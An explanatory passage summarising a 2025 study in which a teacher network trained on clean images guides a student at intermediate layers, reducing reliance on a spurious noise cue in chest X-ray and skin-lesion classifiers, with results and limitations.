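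### Learning from a teacher trained on clean images

A team that can't label a cue in every image may still be able to collect a small set of images without it. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained one network (the teacher) on such a set, then used it to guide a second (the student).

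The teacher learned from 20% of the images, and the student from the other 80%, to which the team had added a cue that always matched the diagnosis. In one version the cue was faint noise across the whole image, a stand-in for differences between scanners. Small linear classifiers attached to the layers of both networks predicted the diagnosis at each depth. The student minimised its ordinary loss plus the difference between its predictions and the teacher's at each of these points:

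loss = L(diagnosis) + Σ KL(student at layer i ‖ teacher at layer i),

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

The table gives AUROC as a percentage on test images in which the noise was unrelated to the diagnosis.

| Training | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the noise cue | 48.9 | 52.1 |
| Guided by the teacher | 68.9 | 77.5 |
| Ordinary, without the noise cue | 70.9 | 74.9 |

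The student performed nearly as well as, or better than, a network that had never trained on the cue, even though the student's own images contained no exceptions. Rebalancing those images could not have achieved this, because the exceptions came from the teacher's images.

The student needed guidance at its intermediate layers. When the teacher guided only the student's final output, AUROC on the chest X-rays was 60.6. Boland and colleagues found that networks trained with the noise became overconfident in their earliest layers, which may explain why guiding only the final output helped so little.

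The student probably still relied on the noise to some extent. On the chest X-rays, its detection rate among patients with the disease differed by 38 percentage points depending on whether the noise pointed to the right diagnosis, compared with 100 points after ordinary training. But even the network trained without the cue had a difference of 13 points, so the noise itself seems to make the disease harder to see.

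The comparison with other repairs gives the teacher an advantage, because methods such as JTT trained without the clean images. A fairer comparison would include last-layer retraining, which could use the same 20% directly.

The method also depends on how clean the teacher's images are. The student did noticeably worse when only 5% of the teacher's positive images contained the noise. "Clean" here meant only that the researchers had not added their artificial cue. The chest X-ray task was to detect a collapsed lung, and Boland and colleagues note that many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest drain fitted during treatment. A teacher trained on those images could learn to rely on the drain and pass that shortcut on to the student.
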